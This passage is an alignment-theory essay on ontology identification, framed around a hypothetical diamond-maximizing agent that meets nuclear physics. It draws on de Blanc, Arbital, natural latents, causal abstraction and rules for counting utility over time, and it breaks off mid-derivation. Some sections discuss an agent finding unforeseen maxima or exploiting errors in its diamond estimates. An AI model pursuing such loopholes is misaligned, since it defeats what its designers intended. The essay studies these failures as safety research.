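In AIXI-atomic's vocabulary, deuterium and tritium are both hydrogen, and heating hydrogen only makes it hotter. Before it sees any nuclear evidence, the agent will give the fusion reactor almost no chance of working and will take the certain 300 tonnes from solar power. This could be a serious mistake about what would happen, but the agent still counts diamond correctly.

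After the evidence arrives, the agent may predict the reactor's instrument readings very well, because the giant computer in its best hypothesis simulates nuclear physics. But it can't represent the reactor as existing in the same world as its goal, because it now treats the hot fuel, the lithium lining and the finished diamonds as contents of the computer's memory. A workshop that makes 1,000 tonnes of diamond therefore scores no higher than one that makes 300, unless the difference affects the universe outside the computer, even though the diamonds could still be weighed. *Ontological crisis* lists the continued use of old goals after such a change as the possible route to catastrophe, whereas an AI that lost all ability to understand the world would pose no threat.

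An agent that used solar power instead of a reactor could still fail this way, because data from any nuclear experiment could lead it to the same hypothesis. And if the designers had written the goal for a model that already included nuclear physics, the agent could switch on a reactor without changing its model. The danger arises when the model changes and the goal isn't updated to match, which can happen without any new physics. According to Arbital, designers will probably meet the problem much earlier, when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent the diamonds it already knows about.

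### Separating the vocabularies

AIXI-atomic fails because its goal and its predictions have to use the same fixed vocabulary. Giving the agent a second vocabulary for predictions isn't enough, as the version with quark universes shows. That agent can describe a fusion reactor perfectly well as a reactor, but it has no rule for recognising carbon in the new description. It needs a link, and de Blanc's φ is one. With φ in place, the agent can predict the reactor's behaviour in nuclear terms and use the map only to score the results:

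EU(*p*) = Σ P₁(*s* | *p*) × U(φ(*s*))

Here P₁ is the probability under the new model, and the formula assumes for simplicity that each final state *s* has one counterpart in the old model. A map that misidentified carbon would give the agent the wrong goal, but would not make it worse at running a reactor.

Finding the map is different, because de Blanc's criterion compares the two models' predictions for every action, and some of those actions could be nuclear. Suppose the new model includes a way to turn helium into carbon, which the maximizer would need. Under the old model, helium always stays helium. The divergence is infinite if the prediction routed through the old model gives no probability to something that can happen under the new one. The search can avoid this only with maps that blur helium and carbon together. One way to do that is to count some helium as carbon, which would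 turn an error in the old model's predictions into an error in the goal.

A designer could reduce this risk by fitting the map only to actions within the range of chemistry, where the two models should agree. The agent needs to recognise carbon only where diamonds can exist, and they can't exist in the reactor's fuel. De Blanc's small example doesn't test this restriction, because its corridor has no region where the old model is much more reliable than elsewhere.

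There is also reason to expect that a good link exists for diamond. Pärnpuu argues that translation is fairly straightforward where philosophers of science can identify a bridge law, which connects a term in one theory to a term in another. One of Pärnpuu's examples is the physical explanation of the chemical bond, which is relevant because the amount of diamond is a count of carbon atoms with certain bonds.

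Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more general result about when an old concept is certain to carry over to a new model. Suppose the old and new models make the same predictions about two parts of the world. If the old concept accounts for everything the two parts have in common, and its value can be worked out from either part alone, then any new model that fully explains how the parts are related must contain enough information to determine the old concept. The theorem also holds approximately. Their standard example is temperature, because any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium can be used to work out the temperature of the rest. The result suggests that de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent could recover its goal from a quantum model of the gas. Because the guarantee requires both models to make the same predictions about the parts in question, it applies more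 naturally to cold matter than to a reactor that the old model gets wrong.

### Whether translation has to come first

Even a good link can leave choices that physics doesn't settle. About 1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has an extra neutron. An agent whose old model treated all carbon atoms as identical has to decide whether the heavier ones count. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning how much people should care about it, and concludes that translating a goal can involve a value judgement. Designers could have the agent put such questions to its programmers, but if its definition of a programmer also involves carbon atoms, it may have trouble identifying them.

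The agent can sometimes choose a plan without answering the question. If only carbon-12 counts, both for an atom and for its four neighbours, about 95 per cent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond still qualify. The yields from fusion and solar power shrink in the same proportion, so the choice between them doesn't change. De Blanc's requirement is too strong here, because the agent only needs a translation good enough to rank the available plans, which may be far from complete.

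*Ontological crisis in humans* suggests that people keep their old ontology and values, and use the formulas of new physics only in limited circumstances, to improve particular predictions. A jeweller can consult a physicist about radiation damage without redefining a diamond in terms of quantum fields. This resembles a multi-level map, a world model that describes the same things at several levels of detail.

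An agent can also act usefully before it knows what its goal refers to. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes an agent that first learns about its environment during a training period, under a separate utility function that rewards learning. Its designers specify the real goal, perhaps with a description or a set of images, and the agent later matches this specification to something in the model it has learned. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning so that it might find a match later. This partly supports de Blanc, since the agent can't pursue its real goal until it finds a match.

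A commenter on Arbital goes further and calls the whole problem an artifact of the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts designers to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter thinks an agent that had learned from its perceptions what a word refers to could use the same process to learn what the word refers to under a new physical theory. Designers would then not need to write a count of tokens labelled 6 by hand, though the commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is still a problem. *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov* gives a reason why: an AI plans using its own internal representations, so designers have to know how these correspond to the things they want it to affect.

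## The view that everything along the way is scored too

An agent that can recognise diamond in whatever model it uses must also know when to count it. The case for separating the goal from the machinery is simplest if only the final stock of diamond matters. But a rule can also count diamond at every moment, so a machine that destroys diamond in its early years lowers the score even if it leads to more diamond later. On a stronger view, a goal must assign a value to every arrangement of matter in a history, including the plasma (the hot gas of nuclei and electrons) inside the reactor.

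### Counting at the end or all the way through

Yudkowsky's 2015 Arbital page on the diamond maximizer defines the utility of a history as the total "Minkowskian interval" that carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. For a single atom, the interval is the time that a clock travelling with it would record. An atom that spends a year in a diamond at rest adds one atom-year to the score. In a diamond moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light, it would add only 0.8 of an atom-year for each year measured by an observer at rest.

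If N(*t*) is the number of carbon atoms that qualify at time *t*, and no diamonds are moving that fast, the score is

U(*h*) = ∫ N(*t*) d*t*

The obvious alternative is to measure the amount of diamond at a single moment *T*, so that U(*h*) = N(*T*). A variant measures the agent's own contribution by subtracting the amount that would have existed at *T* if the agent had shut down as soon as its designers built it. But this amount is the same whichever plan the agent adopts, so subtracting it can't change which plan is best.

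Relativity makes the single-moment rule harder to state. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so the amount of diamond in a galaxy "at time *T*" depends on whose time the designer means. The time-based rule avoids this choice because all observers agree on the interval along an atom's path.

### Twenty years with and without a reactor

Suppose an agent starts with 100 units of diamond and has 20 years. Without a reactor, it adds 10 units a year. Building a reactor uses up 80 units at once and stops production for five years, after which the stock grows by 20 units a year.

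A fusion machine that consumes diamond is plausible. Kraus, Rips and colleagues (2025) point out in *The structure of liquid carbon elucidated by in situ X-ray diffraction* that the National Ignition Facility achieved ignition with a design that surrounds the fuel with diamond. The implosion begins with a shock that takes this diamond just past its melting point.

| | Without a reactor | With a reactor |
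|---|---|---|
| Stock after 5 years | 150 | 20 |
| Stock after 20 years | 300 | 320 |
| Total over 20 years, in unit-years | 4,000 | 2,650 |

Without the reactor, the stock averages 200 units over 20 years, which gives 4,000 unit-years. With it, the 20 surviving units contribute 400 unit-years. The new diamond averages 150 units over the last 15 years and contributes another 2,250.

An agent that counts the final stock of diamond will build the reactor, while one that sums the stock over time won't, even if they make the same predictions and agree on what diamond is.

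Whether the two rules disagree depends on the deadline. The final stock is larger with the reactor if the agent has more than 18 years, and the total over time is larger with it if the agent has more than about 35. For a period of *T* years, where *T* is at least five, the totals are 100*T* + 5*T*² without the reactor and 10*T*² − 80*T* + 250 with it. An agent planning over billions of years would build the reactor under either rule, because the early loss of 80 units would be negligible.

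The time-based rule also requires the agent to forecast the stock in every year, so a delay matters even if the agent could make up the lost production before the deadline. Under the final-stock rule, a delay matters only if it changes the last count. It would in this example, because a reactor that started a year late would leave 300 units, the same as having no reactor.

Neither rule scores the reactor itself. The algebra behind the separation view still works if D(*h*), the amount of diamond in a history, is a total over time instead of the amount at the end. The reactor affects that total only through the diamond it consumes, helps make, or damages with stray neutrons.

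### If there is no final moment

A deadline of 20 years is arbitrary, and an agent with the whole future ahead of it has no natural stopping point. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark contrasts such an agent with one that plays chess or drives a car, whose task lasts for a known, limited time. He doubts that time has a physical end at which the particles' arrangement could be evaluated. If the particles reached the desired arrangement earlier, they typically wouldn't stay in it.

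Summing over time removes the need for a last moment, but if some diamond lasts forever, the total may be infinite under every plan. The agent could then compare running totals. If both plans in the example continued indefinitely, the reactor's total would be higher from about year 35 onward, making it the better plan. This method can't rank two plans whose running totals keep overtaking each other.

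A universe with a finite number of possible states and fixed, deterministic laws must eventually repeat itself, so the agent could also maximise the average stock over one cycle. Nothing before the cycle began would count, including the 80 units that went into the reactor. Tegmark's objection is therefore a serious problem for a rule that relies on a final date, but a designer could choose other rules, each with its own consequences for the reactor.

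Tegmark also argues that, of the goals programmers can now write, only those expressed in physical quantities such as energy, entropy or arrangements of particles are sure to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. A goal about diamond seems to qualify, because his list of probably definable quantities includes the fraction of the universe's matter in the form of *E. coli*, and a crystal is much easier to define than a bacterium.

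However, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. AIXI-atomic also had a goal in physical terms, and it failed when the agent encountered nuclear physics. LessWrong's tutorial on ontology identification notes that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and recommends designs that don't assume today's list of basic ingredients is final.

### The score of a plasma

Tegmark also worries about how much a utility function must cover. It would have to assign a value to every possible arrangement of the universe's particles, and there are more than a googolplex of these (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Most contain no stars, planets or people, and he questions whether anyone could say how good they are.

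This question is easy to answer for diamond, though it is hard for goodness. The reactor's plasma scores zero because it contains no covalent bonds. Seawater, granite and nearly all of the googolplex of possible arrangements also score zero. The definition of diamond applies to all of them without anyone listing them first, just as a rule for counting the letter "e" applies to books that nobody has written.

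Because plasma scores zero, the agent is indifferent to it rather than averse. It is equally indifferent to a tonne of plasma and a tonne of gravel, except where one of them helps or hinders it in making diamond.

This zero also differs from the zero that an agent with an atomic goal gives to every universe made of quarks, because that agent's rule overlooks diamonds that exist. A working rule gives zero to the reactor's fuel and a positive number to the diamonds in the next room. A designer could check for the fault by showing the agent a known diamond after each change of model and seeing whether the score is still positive.

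### Borderline cases of diamond

The harder cases resemble diamond more closely than plasma does. Yudkowsky leaves the precise meaning of "bound" to the reader. He says on Arbital that any crisp definition will do if it has no unforeseen maximum at something people wouldn't regard as diamond. By that standard, an odd case matters if a maximizer could use the same resources to score more from it than from diamond.

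The definition counts the hydrocarbon neopentane by mistake, but this is harmless in this respect because the same carbon would score about five times as much in a large crystal. The opposite error occurs with adamantane, whose ten carbon atoms form the cage that repeats throughout diamond. Adamantane scores zero because hydrogen atoms take up the remaining bonds, so no carbon atom has more than three carbon neighbours.

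Carbon-14 counts as carbon under Arbital's definition, but it decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,730 years. When a carbon-14 atom in a diamond decays, its four neighbours are each left with only three carbon neighbours, so five atoms normally stop counting. An agent planning for millions of years should therefore keep carbon-14 out of its diamonds.

Other crystals satisfy the definition too. In hexagonal diamond, each atom has four carbon neighbours, but the lattice differs from the cubic one of ordinary diamond. Live Science's *In physics first, Chinese scientists create rare 'hexagonal diamond'* describes pure samples about 1.5 millimetres across, which researchers made by heating graphite and squeezing it for ten hours at 20 gigapascals, about 200,000 times atmospheric pressure. The material is harder and stiffer than ordinary diamond, and few people would object if the maximizer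 made it.

BC8 is a carbon crystal denser than diamond that should form at far higher pressures. Each atom still bonds to four others, but in a twisted arrangement. Theorists had predicted it for nearly four decades, and earlier experiments had compressed diamond to 2,000 GPa without producing it. *Single-crystal X-ray diffraction of BC8 carbon near terapascal pressures* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first direct identification.

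They used a laser pulse lasting a billionth of a second to drive a shock of more than 1,100 GPa through a diamond. The shock melted the carbon, and they infer that BC8 crystallised at about 830 to 1,000 GPa as the shock weakened. X-ray diffraction, which reveals a crystal's structure from a pattern of spots, gave a density of 7.19 ± 0.45 grams per cubic centimetre, about twice that of diamond at ordinary pressure.

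The evidence for superdiamond is thin. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *Superdiamond observed for the first time, say Chinese researchers*, points out that the evidence consists of two laser shots and a handful of spots, and that the measured lattice isn't quite the right shape. In each shot, the best group of spots fitting a single crystal contained only three. The fit was good in one shot, with a typical error of 0.48 degrees, and looser in the other, at 1.64 degrees.

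Whether or not the identification is correct, an atom in BC8 is worth as much as an atom in ordinary diamond under Arbital's definition, so the maximizer gains nothing from the extra effort of making BC8. Nobody yet knows whether BC8 would survive a return to normal pressure.

A very successful maximizer might still make BC8 by accident. A ball of diamond roughly three times as wide as the Earth would reach the necessary pressure at its centre under its own weight. If BC8 didn't count, the agent would have a reason to keep its diamond in smaller pieces.

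Far more carbon in one place would resemble a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun. Many white dwarfs have cores of carbon and oxygen that solidify, and journalists sometimes call these stars giant diamonds. The solid region grows outward from the centre over billions of years, according to *White dwarf fundamentals* (2024).

These crystals have little in common with diamond. *White dwarf stars and the Hubble Deep Field* gives the freezing point of carbon in such a core as about 2.1 million degrees. At that temperature, the typical thermal energy is about 180 eV per particle, 50 times the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Electrical forces between the nuclei, rather than chemical bonds, keep them in place. *Can local White Dwarfs constrain Dark Matter interactions?* (2025) describes a lattice of ions in a sea of tightly packed electrons, at densities of a million to ten billion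 grams per cubic centimetre. In the model in *Very Magnetized White Dwarfs with Axisymmetric Magnetic Field* (2016), the nuclei form a body-centred cubic lattice, where each has eight nearest neighbours.

A white dwarf's core therefore scores zero under Arbital's definition, because it contains no covalent bonds. The wording matters because a white dwarf with 0.6 times the mass of the Sun weighs as much as 200,000 Earths. If the designer had asked for carbon nuclei fixed in a crystal, the maximizer could have piled up carbon until gravity compressed it into such a core. That would be an unforeseen maximum of the kind Yudkowsky warns about. The product itself would be under extreme conditions, so the agent would need the physics of dense stars to score an outcome as well as to predict it.

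### Liquid carbon

It is unclear how the definition applies to liquid carbon. Kraus and colleagues melted glassy carbon with a laser-driven shock and measured its structure with X-rays. At about 160 GPa and 7,300 degrees, each atom had an average of 3.78 ± 0.15 nearest neighbours, close to the four in diamond and far from the dozen or so in a simple liquid. They concluded that the atoms form bonds that soon break. *The structure in warm dense carbon* (2019) finds that such short-lived bonds still dominate at temperatures equivalent to 4 eV, slightly more than the energy of a carbon–carbon bond.

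Yet in *Evidence for multiple Liquid-liquid phase transitions in carbon*, Dharma-wardana and Klug (2021) accurately reproduced the liquid's structure with a model of a simple metal that has no covalent bonding. They still describe molten carbon as a metallic fluid with transient covalent bonds. But if models with and without bonds can both match the arrangement of the atoms, the maximizer can't tell from that arrangement how many atoms to count. The designer would have to add something to the definition, such as a minimum time a bond must last.

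This ambiguity would arise in a reactor that used diamond fuel capsules, because each capsule would melt before becoming plasma. It would barely affect the score. The liquid stage lasts nanoseconds, and a year contains about 3 × 10¹⁶ nanoseconds, so under the time-based rule the disputed amount is tiny compared with what the same capsule would add to the score by sitting on a shelf for a year.

### Whether a goal must be defined everywhere

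The designer could instead leave liquid carbon undecided. A LessWrong discussion, *implications of automated ontology identification*, examines whether this is safe, using the example of a system that learns only from cases people could label and then reports whether a diamond is still safe in a vault. One participant thinks the system doesn't need to give an answer in every case. If a plan would take the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassemble it, the system can report that the case is ambiguous, and an agent seeking a clear "yes" can look for another plan.

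The opposing argument starts from two guarantees a designer might want, that the system never wrongly says "yes" and that it can always settle at least one case beyond its examples. A system with both could add each new case to its examples and repeat, apparently without limit. Some of the cases it reached would depend on human values, even though the original examples contained no information about those values. Defenders of this argument suspect that no system can offer both guarantees, though they have no proof. They also ask what a guarantee of safety could mean if some cases have no true answer.

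They give the example of surgery that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would be healthy, but the dog would starve, because its molecules would be incompatible with all the food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't think to call the case ambiguous. The same treatment wouldn't harm a diamond. A system would have to know what people value about dogs and about diamonds to tell the two cases apart.

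The example is a good reason not to rely on a system to notice every case in which a concept breaks down. It is less of a problem for the maximizer, because reflection doesn't change the number of carbon neighbours and the goal requires nothing else.

The maximizer can sometimes choose a plan despite a gap in its goal, as it could with carbon-13. One method is to calculate each plan's score twice, with and without the disputed material. In the 20-year example, the final stocks were 300 units without the reactor and 320 with it. Suppose that 10 of the 320 units were BC8 and the designer hadn't decided whether BC8 counts. The reactor plan would score either 310 or 320, and both beat 300. If 30 units were BC8, it would score either 290 or 320, and the agent would need a ruling or a way to avoid making BC8.

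Scoring disputed material as zero would be simpler and would give the agent no reason to make any, but it wouldn't protect disputed things that already exist. If nobody had decided whether white dwarfs count as diamond, an agent that scored them as zero would treat them as raw material for ordinary diamond. The designer of a diamond maximizer might not mind. But for a goal about people, LessWrong's tutorial raises the same doubt about whether chimpanzees count as people, and a default of zero could do irreversible harm before anyone had settled the question.

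## The view that two linked descriptions are enough

An agent that scores plasma as zero doesn't need to describe the plasma in terms of diamond. It can predict the reactor's behavior in whatever terms work best, and count carbon atoms and bonds only in the ordinary matter that comes out. The goal is then safe as long as the agent can reliably link its nuclear description of the reactor to its chemical description of the workshop.

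### Multi-level maps

An agent with limited computing power can't simulate the world atom by atom. According to Arbital, a realistic diamond maximizer would probably use a multi-level map instead. Its model of an aeroplane would contain wings, and the agent would know that the wings consist of atoms without representing each one. It would model atoms or nuclei only when a task required it.

Engineers already work like this, but when Yudkowsky wrote the page, nobody had proposed a formal theory of it, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Such a theory would have to cover cases where the levels disagree, as when an agent's model of wings gives a flight a 99 per cent chance of success but its model of the atoms in a cracked bolt gives 90 per cent. Yudkowsky's notes suggest starting with two levels, perhaps using half adders, small circuits that can be described as either electronics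 or arithmetic. The agent should be able to fill in only parts of the lower level, handle probabilities, and learn the map between levels from evidence rather than be given one built by hand.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation supplies part of this. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with the example of an information desk. Visitors bring lists of questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to keep the pile small. If questions about fluids and questions about animal populations both require differential equations, the pile stays smallest when the equations are in a separate notebook with both tags. A maximizer that organised its knowledge this way could answer a question about bonds without fetching its notes on neutrons.

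Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same answers must roughly correspond, so agents that use them can translate each other's concepts. But Demski points out that a nearly perfect arrangement doesn't always exist. The theory also counts only the resources used to fetch notebooks and ignores those used to compute with them. This is a serious omission here, because a realistic agent wouldn't need several levels if computing took no resources.

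### The handover list

For the reactor, the link is a list of quantities that pass from the nuclear description to the chemical one. One way to draw up the list is to imagine a closed surface around the reactor. The reactor can affect the workshop only through that surface, so the agent needs to forecast what crosses it. The figures below assume a reactor that releases a gigawatt of fusion power, from about 3.5 × 10²⁰ reactions a second, and turbines that turn 40 per cent of that power into electricity.

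| What crosses the surface | Rough amount | Why the workshop's plan depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 400 megawatts | It runs the presses and furnaces |
| Waste heat | 600 megawatts | It limits where the agent can put things |
| Elements and isotopes | Each day, 100 g of deuterium and 150 g of tritium burned, 200 g of helium made | They determine fuel supplies and raw materials |
| Escaping radiation | A small share of 3.5 × 10²⁰ fast neutrons a second, depending on the shielding | It determines how much shielding to build |

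The agent can discard almost everything else, including the position and velocity of each of the 10²³ or so particles in the fuel, the shape of every eddy, and which nucleus fused with which.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth gives a general reason why such a list can be short. The telephone theorem applies to worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. Information about a system has to pass through successive layers of its surroundings, and noise wipes out most of it on the way. Only information that every layer passes on perfectly still matters far from the system. Information about the total energy leaving the reactor survives this process, but information about the path of one tritium nucleus doesn't.

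The theorem describes the limit of great distance and doesn't specify how far is far enough, so it gives less support to an agent whose workshop is next door. The list can also depend on direction. The interviewer imagines a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting a television programme and the other something else. If a reactor had a gap in its shielding, the agent would have to include neutrons in its forecasts for one side of the building but could ignore them on the other.

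The forecasts should give probabilities instead of single figures. An average of 400 megawatts could mean a steady supply, or 800 megawatts half the time and nothing the rest of the time. A furnace that has to stay hot would work only with the steady supply.

### Leaving something off the list

Suppose the list includes elements but not isotopes. Deuterium and tritium both appear as hydrogen, which is abundant in water, so the agent predicts that the reactor will never run short of fuel. But the reactor burns about 150 grams of tritium a day. If the agent starts with three kilograms, and the lithium lining produces 95 new tritium atoms for every 100 burned, the stock falls by about 7.5 grams a day and runs out after about 13 months.

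In the earlier choice, fusion power would yield 1,000 tonnes of diamond and solar power 300. If the fusion workshop needed ten years to make its 1,000 tonnes, the workshop would stop with little more than 100 tonnes. The agent would count those tonnes correctly but would have chosen the worse plan.

An omission can hide a benefit as well as a harm. Some stars fuse helium into carbon, and a maximizer that had used up its carbon would want a machine that did the same. If its list included power but not elements, it would value the machine as a power station and overlook the carbon. An agent that left out waste heat might store its diamonds somewhere hot enough for them to burn, which takes roughly 800 degrees in air. One that left out escaping radiation would miss any harm neutrons did to the product.

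### Testing the link

Researchers study links of this kind under the name of causal abstraction. Let M be the detailed model, E the simpler one and τ the translation from M's terms to E's. If μ is a change to the detailed model and ν is the corresponding change to the simpler one, the link is consistent when

τ(M(do μ)) = E(do ν)

Here "do" means making the change deliberately instead of waiting for it to happen. For the reactor, μ might be a 10 per cent cut in fuel flow. The agent can run the nuclear model with less fuel and translate the result into electric power, or it can use a simple rule that relates the fuel valve to the power supply. Both methods should give the same number of megawatts.

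A translation between two models can be inaccurate. The framework used in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) permits any translation that reaches every state of the simpler model, so it needs a separate measure of how far the two models disagree. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) notes that some disagreement is normal because abstraction ignores small differences. That paper combines the errors over many environments and changes. The choice of environments matters because a plain average can look good even if the link fails badly in a rare one.

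A link may also work for one question and not for another. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) allows for this in its definitions. A chemical description is enough to find how many carbon atoms in a crystal have four carbon neighbours, but not how long the tritium will last. The maximizer needs a link that works for every question relevant to the amount of diamond, and there are far fewer of these than there are questions about the reactor.

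Omissions are hard to detect by observation alone. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than thirty measures could tell good explanations from bad ones. They used ten systems for which researchers agree on the right high-level explanation, and created mismatches by altering either the system or the explanation. Only measures based on deliberately changing variables in the system were reliable, and only if they also changed the variables that the explanation left out.

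Similarly, records from a reactor that has always run behind intact shielding will fit a list that doesn't mention radiation. Someone has to vary the radiation and watch the workshop to discover the omission. The best measure that Méloux and colleagues tested needed as few as 30 sampled changes, but a real reactor has far more variables to leave out than their simulations. A small random sample would mostly disturb individual particles that make no difference. An engineer would do better to choose the tests using physics, starting with what can pass through a wall.

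### Finding "diamond" in a richer model

After the agent's machinery produces ordinary matter, the agent still has to recognise diamond in it, and its model may describe that matter as nuclei and electrons. De Blanc's map does this by comparing how states behave. Arbital suggests searching for a structure in which an object contains six each of three kinds of smaller object and shares some of them with four similar objects arranged in a tetrahedron. A program that searched for this structure could run again whenever the model changed.

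One contributor to an online discussion of the diamond problem thinks that large language models make the search much easier. Such a model has learned diamond's crystal structure, hardness, price and industrial uses, along with the half-life of carbon-14 and the quarks in a neutron. The contributor argues that these facts are so closely connected that one mapping between them and any other ontology will fit better than the rest, even if the other ontology is larger and more sophisticated. Physicists can similarly find Newton's mechanics within relativistic quantum theory, as the approximation that works for large, slow objects.

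The density of the web matters because a short description can fit more than one thing. An atom of anticarbon would have six antiprotons in its nucleus and six positrons around it, and it would form crystals almost exactly like those of carbon. Arbital's structural description therefore fits a diamond made of anticarbon, but a language model's web of facts does not, because it includes that people wear diamonds on their fingers, and an antimatter diamond would annihilate with the finger. Nobody has proved, however, that the best fit for a richer description is always unique.

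Paul Christiano, the Arbital commenter who called the problem an artifact of the diamond example, thinks that an agent's beliefs about what a word refers to will both follow its beliefs about physics and help it revise them. The history of chemistry fits this account. When physicists discovered the nucleus, chemists already knew that "carbon" referred to the main ingredient of soot, and they learned something new about soot instead of losing track of it. Christiano later added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection.

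These arguments are about understanding a word, which isn't the same as wanting what it refers to. A geologist can know exactly what diamond is without wanting to own any. The contributor who proposed using language models accepts that the proposal doesn't solve the separate problem of training an agent to pursue real diamonds and not to exploit errors in whatever estimates their amount.

### Natural latents

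Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that some old concepts carry over to a new model. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world to which both models assign the same probabilities, Λ the old concept, and Λ′ whatever the new model uses to explain how the parts are related. If Λ and Λ′ each account for everything the parts have in common (mediation), and either part alone is enough to work out Λ (redundancy), then Λ is a function of Λ′. A concept that satisfies mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent.

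Intuitively, the proof works because everything the two parts have in common has to pass through Λ′. Each part alone determines Λ, so they have the value of Λ in common, and Λ′ must therefore contain it.

They also prove that a concept without redundancy has no such guarantee. The new model could use X₁ itself as its explanation, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. Λ could then be recovered from that model only if it could be worked out from X₁ alone. The new model could equally use X₂, so the guarantee requires that Λ be recoverable from either variable alone.

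The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy. If Λ′ fails mediation by ε₁ bits and Λ fails redundancy by ε₂ bits, then knowing Λ′ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Λ′ is the bias, and Λ is the side that comes up more often. The bias accounts for everything the batches share, so ε₁ is zero. The two batches usually have the same majority side, and seeing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's, so ε₂ is 0.058. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

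A diamond crystal seems to meet the conditions approximately. Two distant pieces of it have the same lattice, with the same spacing and orientation, and an observer can determine the lattice from either piece alone. Once the lattice is known, knowing how the atoms vibrate in one piece barely helps predict how they vibrate in the other. A nuclear or quantum model that predicts cold crystals equally well should therefore contain the lattice in some form. The amount of diamond isn't a natural latent, because an observer can't tell from one piece how large the whole crystal is. But an agent that can recognise the lattice wherever it occurs can work out the amount by counting the atoms.

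The agent's chemical and nuclear models can disagree completely about the plasma, provided they agree about cold crystals. Even about cold crystals, they are unlikely to agree exactly. Diamond that is almost pure carbon-12 conducts heat about 50 per cent better than natural diamond at room temperature, and a model that ignores isotopes would not predict this. In the comments on their post, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the guarantee can fail when the models agree only approximately, although a version based on the lengths of computer programs still holds. They also warn against applying the theory directly to language models, so it offers little support for the argument from a dense web of facts.

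Another difficulty is that redundancy is a strict requirement. A looser kind of concept is easier to find in data. Each part alone provides all the information about such a concept that the two parts provide together, but that may not be enough to determine its value. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that wherever a looser concept exists, a strict one also exists, with an error no more than a fixed multiple of the looser one's. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in the proof.

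Lorell (2026) proved the result in *Redux* after about a month of work with language models, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The strict concept's total error is at most 1,771 times the looser one's, and later contributors reduced this multiple to 96. With a multiple of 96, a looser concept with an error of 0.001 bits guarantees a strict one with an error below 0.1 bits. Numerical tests suggest the true multiple is around 2.

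A multi-level map needs concepts at several levels, but natural latents describe only one. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result, which also covers concepts that divide into smaller pieces. Eisenstat's result is closer to what the maximizer needs, but its guarantee for each piece is weaker, because one agent may need both a concept and the broader concepts above it to recover the other agent's version.

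### Familiar diamonds and unfamiliar routes

A link that works in familiar cases may still fail in unfamiliar ones. Another participant in the discussion about language models made this objection. They agreed that it would be fairly easy to build an agent that increases the number of diamonds in familiar contexts, but said the original problem was to build one that maximizes diamond even in unfamiliar contexts, which would be harder. *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* similarly criticizes people who respond to the problem with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts.

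The contributor asked in reply which part of the proposal works only in familiar contexts. The proposal measures diamond in moles, limits the share of carbon-14, and excludes atoms too close to a crystal's surface or to a defect in its lattice. Apart from some standard terms about cause and effect, it consists of crystallography and isotope ratios. The contributor admits that it may contain mistakes, but expects a finite number of them, which crystallographers, geologists and jewellers could help find.

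This is a good reply about the reactor, because the agent is making a familiar product in an unfamiliar way. The specification describes the crystal and doesn't mention the source of the electricity. A jeweller couldn't tell a diamond pressed with fusion power from one pressed with solar power, provided that the reactor hadn't altered the stone.

The objection has more force when the machinery widens the range of possible products. An agent with only a press must use the carbon it finds. With nuclear machinery it can also choose the isotopes, and with a sufficiently powerful accelerator it could in principle make anticarbon. An anticarbon diamond would score zero under a specification that requires six protons, but would count in full under one that requires carbon's chemical behaviour. The designer may never have noticed this difference, but a maximizer would if it found a way to make the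 disputed product with fewer resources than the real one.

The designer could guard against this by counting only crystals whose isotopes and structure match those of crystals people have already examined. The agent might miss some acceptable diamond, but it could still use whatever reactor made the most of the familiar kind.

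## Whether the goal's own terms can carry the predictions

An agent wouldn't need a second description of its reactor if it could predict what each plan would do using only the terms of its goal. Computer scientists who study planning have worked out when a coarse description is enough to make such predictions. A goal's terms usually don't meet those conditions, but the agent can repair the description without changing the goal.

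The standard setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves through a set of states by choosing actions. Each state carries a reward, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the action. For the diamond maximizer, let the reward be the amount of diamond in the present state. The sum of the rewards is then the utility of a history under the rule that counts diamond at every moment.

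A state abstraction groups detailed states that the agent then treats as the same. It preserves reward if every state in a group has the same reward. The goal's own terms directly define such a grouping, which puts two states together whenever they contain the same amount of diamond, so an agent that uses it never miscounts the diamond.

### A full tank and an empty one

Suppose a workshop has no diamond yet. Its reactor's fuel tank is either full or empty, and both states get the label "no diamond". If the agent runs the reactor with a full tank, it will have a diamond at the next step with probability 0.9. With an empty tank, the probability is 0.1, because the workshop's batteries sometimes hold enough charge to press one diamond.

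An agent that knows only the label has to average these figures. If *w* is the probability that the tank is full, then

P(diamond | "no diamond", run) = 0.9 × *w* + 0.1 × (1 − *w*)

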